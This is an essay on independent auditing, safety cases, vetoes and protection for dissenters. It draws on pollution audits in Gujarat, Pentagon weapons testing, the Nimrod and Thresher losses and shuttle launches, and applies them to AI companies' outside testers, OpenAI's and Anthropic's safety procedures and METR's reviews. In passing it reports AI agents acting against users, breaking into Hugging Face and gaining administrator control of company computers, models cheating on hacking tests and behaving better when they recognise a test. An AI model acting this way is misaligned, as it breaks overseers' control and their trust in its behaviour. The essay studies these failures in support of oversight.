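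The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which probably had the most to lose from an honest report. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Accurate reports would probably have done little to reduce river pollution if the regulator had never acted on them.

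### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, because they had too few plants to try each part separately. They argue that the parts depended on one another. If nobody takes second readings, a factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor. Second readings have less effect if auditors can still win contracts by being known as lenient. Even an auditor whom the factory can't dismiss can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

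There is some evidence on the individual parts. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Nobody randomised that date, so another change at the same time could explain the jump, but it is hard to think of a likely one. At plants under the old rules, auditors also reported more accurately when the colleges had recently re-measured one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

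According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator later adopted two parts of the reform for its own audits and now requires random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. Duflo and colleagues knew of no earlier reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors paid by the firms they audit. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the country's financial regulator told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

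The experiment is weaker evidence about rockets and AI models, for two reasons. First, Gujarat's auditors were mostly making up numbers, whereas most of the overconfident people at NASA seem to have believed what they said. Better pay and random assignment remove a reason to lie, but they don't correct sincere mistakes. Second, another team could remeasure a chimney ten days later and find out who was right, but nobody can run a similar check on a claim that a model has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster.

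For narrower claims, something close to the Gujarat checks is possible. An outside team could repeat a random fifth of the tests behind an AI company's decision, without telling the company beforehand which ones, and compare the scores. The lack of warning would matter because advance notice let factories in Gujarat run their filters on the day their auditor came, and a model that recognises a test can similarly behave better during it.

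### The Pentagon's test office

The best-known independent test office in government is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. A letter from Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) traces the office to the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office.

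The Army, Navy and Air Force still run most tests of their own weapons. The office oversees those tests and judges whether a weapon works in combat conditions before full production begins. Its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so an officer in charge of a late and expensive weapon can't stop the director from telling Congress that it doesn't work. The law also requires an unclassified annual report.

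This arrangement is unusually strong on paper, but its effect is hard to measure. According to the letter, the reports help to get critical faults fixed, but it doesn't count the weapons that improved as a result. There is also no control group like Gujarat's, which here would be a random set of weapons that the office left alone. The events of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of how such an office can lose its independence.

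In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to reduce its civilian staff to 30. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), while Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives a figure of 94 employees. The number of civilian posts had recovered to 45 by September 2025. In his order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year.

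The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). In the four years before the cuts, it had stayed between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall. The office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster route for buying weapons. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use that route to avoid some legally required tests.

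The office lost seniority as well as staff. Its deputy directors had ranked about level with a two-star general, which helped them in arguments with the officers who ran weapons programmes. The office gave their duties to lower-ranking staff who did not supervise anyone. It also lost access to much of its test data for about two months, because the order had stopped work by the Institute for Defense Analyses, the outside contractor that kept the data.

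GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee tests, and that weapons were now more likely to reach soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls". When a weapon's faults go undocumented, the people who buy and use it may be more confident in it than they should be, even though the weapon itself is no worse. GAO did not identify a weapon to which this had happened. Much of its evidence came from the office's remaining staff, who had good reason to dislike the cuts but were also the people who knew the workload.

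Some former officials were less worried, telling Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That may be right, since the services do their own tests and fix many faults themselves. Hegseth openly accepted some extra risk, saying in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, he thought soldiers would be in more danger from waiting for a new weapon than from getting one that had been tested less. That trade may be reasonable, but without good tests nobody can tell how much risk the Pentagon is accepting.

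On 30 July 2026 the office also removed 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon justified the removal by saying that enemies could use AI to combine details from the reports and find weaknesses in American weapons. AI can do this, but anyone who wanted the older reports had already had years to copy them. POGO (2026), a group that campaigns for government accountability, argues that the removal appears to break federal law. On 17 August it found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site for anyone who knew the addresses, and it has published its own copies.

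Congress has tried to defend the office, with limited success so far. The defence law for 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but Warren and her colleagues say the Pentagon is not complying. The Pentagon also missed a deadline to explain to Congress how the cuts affected testing, and still had not explained by May 2026. The House version of the next defence bill has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to the tracking site Bill Sponsor. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that work on a negotiated final version is under way.

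The 1983 law gave the Pentagon's operational testing office a direct line to Congress and a duty to publish, but the Secretary of Defense kept control of its budget, staff and rank. Hegseth could therefore make the office less effective without changing any of its findings. In Gujarat, by contrast, factories lost control of both who audited them and how much the auditor was paid.

### What outside testers of AI companies may see

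In the United States, outside testers have even less security than the Pentagon's office, because AI companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". An AI company can decline to invite back a critical tester, much as a factory in Gujarat could replace a strict auditor. Chan also attributes short deadlines and limited access to this voluntary arrangement, but doesn't say that anyone has softened a report because of it.

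Those limits can be severe. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Often their only access to the model is a single connection shared with other testers, with a cap on the number of requests they can send. Testing for rare failures takes thousands of attempts, so the cap may determine in advance what the testers can conclude.

Cost also limits what independent testers can do. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy those flaws on a market where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. If only AI companies can afford such tests, nobody else will know the results.

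Some outsiders have seen much more. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with much private information. It published 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR could therefore see unflattering evidence and publish it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also published unflattering results. Platformer reports that in one of its recent hacking studies, every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. No single company has much reason to feel singled out when a tester criticises all of them together.

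The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that outsiders can add useful information even under tight terms. OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research six days, spread over July and August 2026. Their 91-page report corrected the public account of how many agents took part and why. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote in a separate essay that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", so OpenAI evidently did not prevent the investigators from making alarming statements in public.

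But OpenAI decided which events the outside investigators would study. OpenAI reported that between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator control of a group of computers that supported its research. This was arguably more serious than the attack on Hugging Face, because agents with that control might have been able to hide copies of themselves inside the company. The July incident fell outside the investigators' remit, and their detailed account covers only the week before, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's brief description of it.

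The investigators also depended on OpenAI for one of their main tools, the model GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyse thousands of pages of transcripts in six days. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had carried out the break-in. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it. They had little choice given the deadline, but few auditors would let a party suspected of involvement analyse the evidence.

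Before the investigators published their report, METR had said that a proper investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for signs of what caused the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks outside testers also start too late. A dangerous model can do harm while a company is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so Hobbhahn wants outside testing to start during training. Companies would then have to show unfinished work to people they don't employ.

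*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest, but judging by the results in Gujarat, a rule about who picks the auditor may be at least as useful. A public body could assign a tester to each new model and pay it from a common fund that AI companies contribute to. This would be harder than in Gujarat because very few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, whereas dozens of audit firms were qualified there. Even if only two or three AI testers were qualified, assigning one at random would still stop a company from dropping a tester it disliked.

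### Do outsiders know enough?

Outsiders usually know a system less well than the people who built it. They may miss a fault that an insider would spot, or mistake something harmless for a fault. Replacing a company's own testers with independent ones may therefore make its safety claims less accurate, even if it reduces bias.

The Gujarat experiment doesn't test this objection, because the same firms did the audits under both sets of rules, so the auditors became more independent without losing expertise. The Pentagon's office is a better example of the problem. After the cuts, its staff told GAO that they had to oversee weapons in fields they did not know, and the office was short of people who understood electronic warfare. The staff were still independent of the programmes they oversaw, but they were less able to judge whether a test was good.

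Outside testers can be more useful than a company's own testers even if they find fewer flaws, provided they report enough of what they find. Suppose a company's own testers find 80% of serious flaws, but only 60% of those findings reach the decision-maker in a clear form. The decision-maker then learns of 48% of the flaws. If outsiders find only 60% of the flaws but clearly report 95% of those, the decision-maker learns of 57%. But if a short deadline cuts the share the outsiders find to 40%, the decision-maker learns of only 38%, and the company's own testers become the better choice.

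These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why time and access matter. An AI company that gives outside testers a few days and a slow connection may get less accurate information than its own staff could provide, while its safety claim looks stronger because outsiders took part.

A company can also use both groups. With the first set of numbers, the decision-maker would learn of 78% of the flaws if one group's chance of finding and reporting a flaw didn't depend on whether the other group did. The real gain would be smaller, since a flaw that is hard for one group to find is often hard for the other. But insiders tend to fail because of pressure and outsiders because of ignorance, so using both should still help somewhat.

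Outsiders can learn more if the company lets them. METR found the faults in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees because it could read the questions, which the published report did not include. Interviews with staff after an incident, which METR has requested, would also help because the people who watched the test may know where to look.

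## Do written safety cases keep testers' doubts in view?

A safety case should give every reader the kind of access that METR had to Anthropic's staff survey. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It must show how each piece of evidence supports that conclusion. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Other industries followed, and AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024.

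A safety case that works keeps a tester's doubt alongside the claim it calls into question until the decision-maker has seen it. On the slide about the space shuttle Columbia's wing, the most important doubt appeared in the last lines, under a reassuring title.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose an AI company has to show that a new model won't help criminals break into computers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template for this kind of argument. The claims below come from that template, and the other entries are invented to show how the parts fit together.

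| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable hacking risk |
| First sub-claim | The model would not make ordinary attacks easier, even without its safeguards |
| Second sub-claim | The model poses no risk of new kinds of attack |
| Evidence for the first sub-claim | Skilled testers using the model did no better at breaking into practice networks than testers without it |
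| Assumption | The testers' tools were as good as the ones criminals will have |
| Defeater | Better tools could let the same model succeed |

A defeater is a doubt that would invalidate a claim if correct. The defeater in the table is serious, as the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score showed. The company could repeat the tests with better tools, add safeguards and change the claim to match, or leave the doubt unresolved and list it as a risk the decision-maker accepts.

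The evidence also needs an argument for why it supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues complain that the template goes straight from the second sub-claim to the evidence for it. A reader learns that testers found no new kinds of attack, but not why they would have found one if the model were capable of it.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air.

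The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod that should have caught this sort of danger. Haddon-Cave found that the work had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. BAE Systems left many of the hazards on its list open or unclassified, and did not make clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many.

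The Nimrod's safety case recorded doubts in the form of open hazards, but the people in charge accepted it without making anyone resolve them. The people who wrote it also had little doubt about the aircraft as a whole. At Thiokol, a safety case could have preserved the worried engineers' many objections to the Challenger launch. When everyone involved is already convinced that a system is safe, there are no such doubts for a safety case to preserve.

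The Nimrod accident does not show that safety cases do more harm than good. The hot pipe had been in the aircraft for decades before anyone wrote a safety case for it, and nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case reveals a fault in time. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

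### Writing the case against

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the task of arguing that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. An engineer who has to find ways the system could kill someone will read the same drawings differently.

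The usual answer is to have other people look for defeaters, the doubts that could undermine a safety case's argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend using critics from inside and outside the company, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. The developer then ranks the doubts by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the argument, and how much work they would take to resolve.

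This answers much of Leveson's objection, provided that the critics don't share the authors' assumptions. A second team that also trusted the Nimrod's 30-year record might have raised few doubts about its safety. The ranking is efficient because it starts with the doubts that take the least work to resolve, but a company in a hurry may never get to the ones that take more.

Critics also need to start early. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because its engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and firing birds into the finished engine is only one step in showing that. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI rely too heavily on tests of the finished model, in which developers find nothing seriously wrong and conclude that it is safe to release. By then the company has spent most of the money, so a critic who finds a defeater is asking it to give up far more than it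 would have a few months earlier.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That fairly describes a good safety case, but Greenblatt is worried about what companies will write under commercial pressure.

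### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker who reads a safety case will want to know how likely it is to be right. Barrett and colleagues tried to work this out for part of the hacking argument, using a method called Assurance 2.0. The method requires its users to check the logic, search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and judge the remaining risks. They can also estimate their confidence in each part of the argument and combine the estimates.

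The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to be true for the claim to hold. If the parts are independent and confidence in each is 95%, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. A more cautious method adds the seven 5% doubts to get 35%, which leaves at least 65% confidence whether or not the parts are independent.

With either method, Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in each part of the fragment to reach 95% confidence in the whole. An argument with 100 such parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Few people can honestly claim that much confidence in a judgement about what hackers will do next year. Several arguments for the same claim would help if they were independent.

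The claim may also include a probability, which is separate from confidence in the argument. Suppose a company argues that a model has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so an executive who sees only the "one in a million" figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50.

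A trustworthy source for that 5% is hard to find, because experts disagree and outsiders can't easily check how an expert reached a figure. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of experts in a Delphi exercise, where a panel makes estimates and revises them after seeing the others' answers. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of models may repeat the same mistake every time. The team concluded that reliable numbers are hard to get, but that trying to produce them still improves a safety case by exposing its weakest parts. That seems right, and it is a reason to show decision-makers the list of doubts instead of a single percentage.

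Decision-makers also have to understand the safety cases they read. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a 2026 paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, warns that a well-written safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write the documents. It proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and that they list what they don't understand. The researchers worked through a decision at a fictional robotics company, and the exercise led them to change both the system and the argument for its safety. They have not yet given the tests to a real decision-maker.

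### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, makes the search for defeaters (reasons a safety argument might be wrong) a formal step. The guidelines call for structured safety documents before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, which can teach it to cheat if cheating scores well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

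Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team explains how it will discourage misbehaviour, keep the model contained and monitor what it does. Someone from another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The documents go to several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can block the training run.

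The leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews. This encourages the leader to get the argument right, but also to make it look better than it is. OpenAI's internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors should get enough access to check them. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole.

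A rule like this would have helped on the night before the Challenger launch. Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, would have received Thiokol's objection along with the managers' answer to it. Reinartz could not have decided on his own to leave the objection out.

However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called them a great improvement but would let the board and technical staff block runs too. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks, since it leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

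There is some evidence that OpenAI's decisions now depend on safety evidence. In August, before it published the guidelines, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing its releases.

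It is harder to show that a written safety case changed anything. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day it published the guidelines, but it attributed the cancellation to researchers' test results, and the guidelines don't cover release decisions. No public evidence links either the August hold or the cancellation to a written dissent.

A useful dissent also depends on its writer's willingness to be frank. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had helped lead its work on safety cases. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it encourages critical debate, Financial Express reported. If the three are right, staff could hold back in their dissents even if the company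 follows every step of its guidelines.

In November OpenAI brought in four outside organisations to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo will spend four months checking claims, including the claim that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a tester privately tells Apollo about a doubt and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined, but the public may never learn what the doubt was.

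### Anthropic's reviewed reports

Anthropic began publishing criticism alongside its own safety arguments in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released it with a review by an internal team and another by METR. Both reviews came after the models were in use, so the exercise was practice for later decisions.

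Anthropic gave METR both its unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of the internal critique, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). This is an advantage over an ordinary audit, because an outsider can see what concerns staff had and whether the final report addressed them.

The best-documented effect of an outside review is a correction to the text. METR formally began reviewing Anthropic's argument about automated research on 6 March 2026, after Opus 4.6 had gone on sale. It sent a list of disagreements later that month and published its review in May, when the model had been in public use for months and only the report's wording could still change. METR wrote one version of its review about the existing report and another about the revision it expected from Anthropic. The main change, to the sentence about the missing answer, did not alter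 METR's overall verdict.

The reviews of the August 2026 report also came late for decisions about the models it covered. The report assessed models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared almost four months later, on 5 November. Outside critics could influence a release only if they saw the argument before the release, or if the company agreed beforehand to withdraw a model after a bad review.

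*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, as Mowshowitz pointed out when the report appeared. Anthropic did include a review by its own AI model, Claude. Claude may be good at spotting errors in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence on whether Anthropic's models are hiding something.

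METR had much more access for a broader study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. However, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, to avoid helping rival developers, had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of what Anthropic removed was open to more than one interpretation. Much like an executive who gets a summary from the testers, readers of the assessment know that the reviewers were uncertain but can't examine most of the evidence behind that uncertainty.

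## Do vetoes and protection for dissenters change decisions?

OpenAI's written dissents bring doubts to the people who approve a training run, but their effect depends on how much power the doubter has. Someone with a right to be heard can argue with the decision-maker, who is free to ignore the argument. Roger Boisjoly, for example, was heard at length the night before the Challenger launch but could not stop it. A right to have dissent recorded puts the objection on file under the objector's name, so the decision-maker can't later claim ignorance. Someone with the power to stop a decision can keep the system out of use until others have dealt with the objection.

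### Proof before a submarine sails

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown, but the Navy believes that at least one pipe joint gave way and flooded the engine room. During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers had tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on the understanding that the inspection would not delay the submarine. About 14% of the tested joints were substandard. If the untested joints were no better, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

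*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, describes SUBSAFE, the safety programme that the Navy set up within two months of the accident. SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and bring it back to the surface. Before a new submarine can begin sea trials, its programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, must present the safety evidence to a certifying official. Representatives of the technical authority, which sets the engineering standards, and the safety office, which audits the work, must attend and agree. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

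The evidence consists of signed records of each weld, test and material. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail. Many of the designers and senior managers also go on the sea trials, so their own safety depends on the joints.

By October 2003 the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. From 1915 to 1963 it had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. After that it lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had not been certified. If the old rate had continued, the chance of losing no more than one submarine in 40 years would have been about 1 in 40,000.

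The record is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it may reflect better submarines rather than SUBSAFE. The old loss rate includes the primitive boats of the First World War as well as nuclear submarines. If losses had already fallen to one every ten years by the time Thresher sank, a record this good would have had a 9% chance of occurring without SUBSAFE. The Navy also changed its design rules, materials, audits and training at the same time, and had no comparison group.

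It is even harder to attribute the clean record to the power to stop certification, because Sullivan did not report how often anyone had used it. The safety office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, so its independence can't explain the first 22 years of that record.

The mid-1980s provide more direct evidence for separate checkers. Audits by the new office and a review by senior engineers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. Challenger's loss in January 1986 added urgency to the review. This was the sort of drift that Vaughan described at NASA, and the Navy's checkers noticed it before any certified submarine had been lost.

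### NASA's separate technical authority

NASA was already studying the Navy's SUBSAFE programme when it lost the shuttle Columbia. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), dated six weeks before the accident, listed SUBSAFE's strengths, including compliance checks by people outside programme management and very few waivers, whereas the shuttle had thousands.

After the accident, NASA separated its engineers' chain of command from that of its programme managers. Rex Geveden, then NASA's associate administrator, told the agency's *ASK Magazine* (2006) that a programme manager could previously end a discussion by saying there was no time to make a structure stronger. Under the new arrangement, engineers had their own line to the top of the agency, where Geveden could settle disputes between the two sides.

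This gave NASA's engineers less power than the Navy's technical authority had. They could make sure a disagreement reached senior officials, who could still decide against them.

### Two "no-go" votes

In June 2006 NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. Foam ramps on its fuel tank kept ice from forming on some metal fittings, and pieces of this foam tended to break off during launch. Engineers had tried a new design, but it failed in a wind tunnel, so NASA planned to fly with the old one.

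The largest piece known to have come off these ramps weighed 0.09 pounds (about 40 grams), and computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds were possible. The piece that doomed Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds, but a much smaller one could still be disastrous if it hit the wrong place at the wrong moment. Engineers classed the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe within about 100 flights. According to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), no shuttle had ever flown with a risk that NASA officially classed as unacceptable.

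Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted "no-go" at the final review. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a safety panel and a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also opposed flying with the ramps as they were. Michael Griffin, the NASA administrator, decided to launch anyway.

Griffin thought the engineers had put the ramps in the wrong category. He also argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, NASA might lose the vehicle but not the crew, who could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010 with the station still unfinished, so he was willing to risk the vehicle. He said he would not want to continue the programme after another major accident.

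O'Connor and Scolese accepted this reasoning. On the certificate for the flight, each wrote by hand that he was "no-go" but did not object to the launch, because the crew had a refuge. O'Connor considered the risk "just barely" unacceptable and said he had voted against the launch to make sure the decision went to the highest level. He acknowledged that the refuge had a weakness, because a rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, which there was no time to redesign.

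The votes did not stop the launch, but they ensured that the person who accepted the risk had heard the case against it and had to defend the decision in public. Neither was true of NASA's top officials in 1986. However, the dissenters had no further appeal, because it would normally have gone to Griffin, who had attended the review and already made up his mind.

Discovery flew in July and landed safely, which shows almost nothing about who was right. If "probable" means a 50% chance of catastrophe in 100 flights, Discovery had about a 99.3% chance of avoiding such an accident even if the engineers were right about the ramps. NASA planned about 17 more flights, and the chance of getting through all of them would have been 89%. Measuring the foam that came off the ramps would test the engineers' models much better than counting safe landings.

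An accident would not have proved Griffin wrong to launch either, because he had accepted some risk to the vehicle in exchange for finishing the station. It would have been stronger evidence against his view that the engineers had overestimated the danger.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On paper, the four members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have more power than O'Connor and Scolese had. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI confirmed the committee's powers in October 2025, when it needed two state attorneys general to accept its new corporate structure. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

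The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter can attend the for-profit company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. On safety matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

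Soon afterwards, a reporter asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted.

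The committee has therefore affected the timing of releases. But Kolter did not explain what was wrong with the models or whether they were safer after the delay. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI may respect the committee, or the committee may ask only for what the company is willing to give. A veto can also work without anyone using it, because a team that expects a hard review may fix problems beforehand.

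Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff to examine test results. All of them except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they oversee. A committee that relies on management's summaries can say no, but is otherwise in much the same position as NASA's top officials before Challenger.

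The committee's best-documented power is over releases, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines let any one of several senior leaders refuse some training runs.

### Three dismissals

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the secret designs of its models. Security staff found that some of them had sent that person disappearing Signal messages. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

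Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak says OpenAI gave only one reason, the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

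Balesni says OpenAI complained about too much contact with outside safety groups and implied that Balesni had leaked company secrets, which Balesni denies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI gave access to an executive's email as its reason for dismissing Wang. Wang says OpenAI granted the access for recruiting and that the IT department did not act on a request to remove it. In their joint letter, the three wrote that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts. They also denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's new model designs, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

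OpenAI, however, says that an investigation found repeated violations of clear rules on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. The company denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group.

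The public evidence doesn't settle why the three researchers were dismissed. OpenAI has not described the breach, though employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private. The researchers have not produced a document that links their dismissal to their warnings. They might have used disappearing messages to hide a leak or simply to protect their privacy. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

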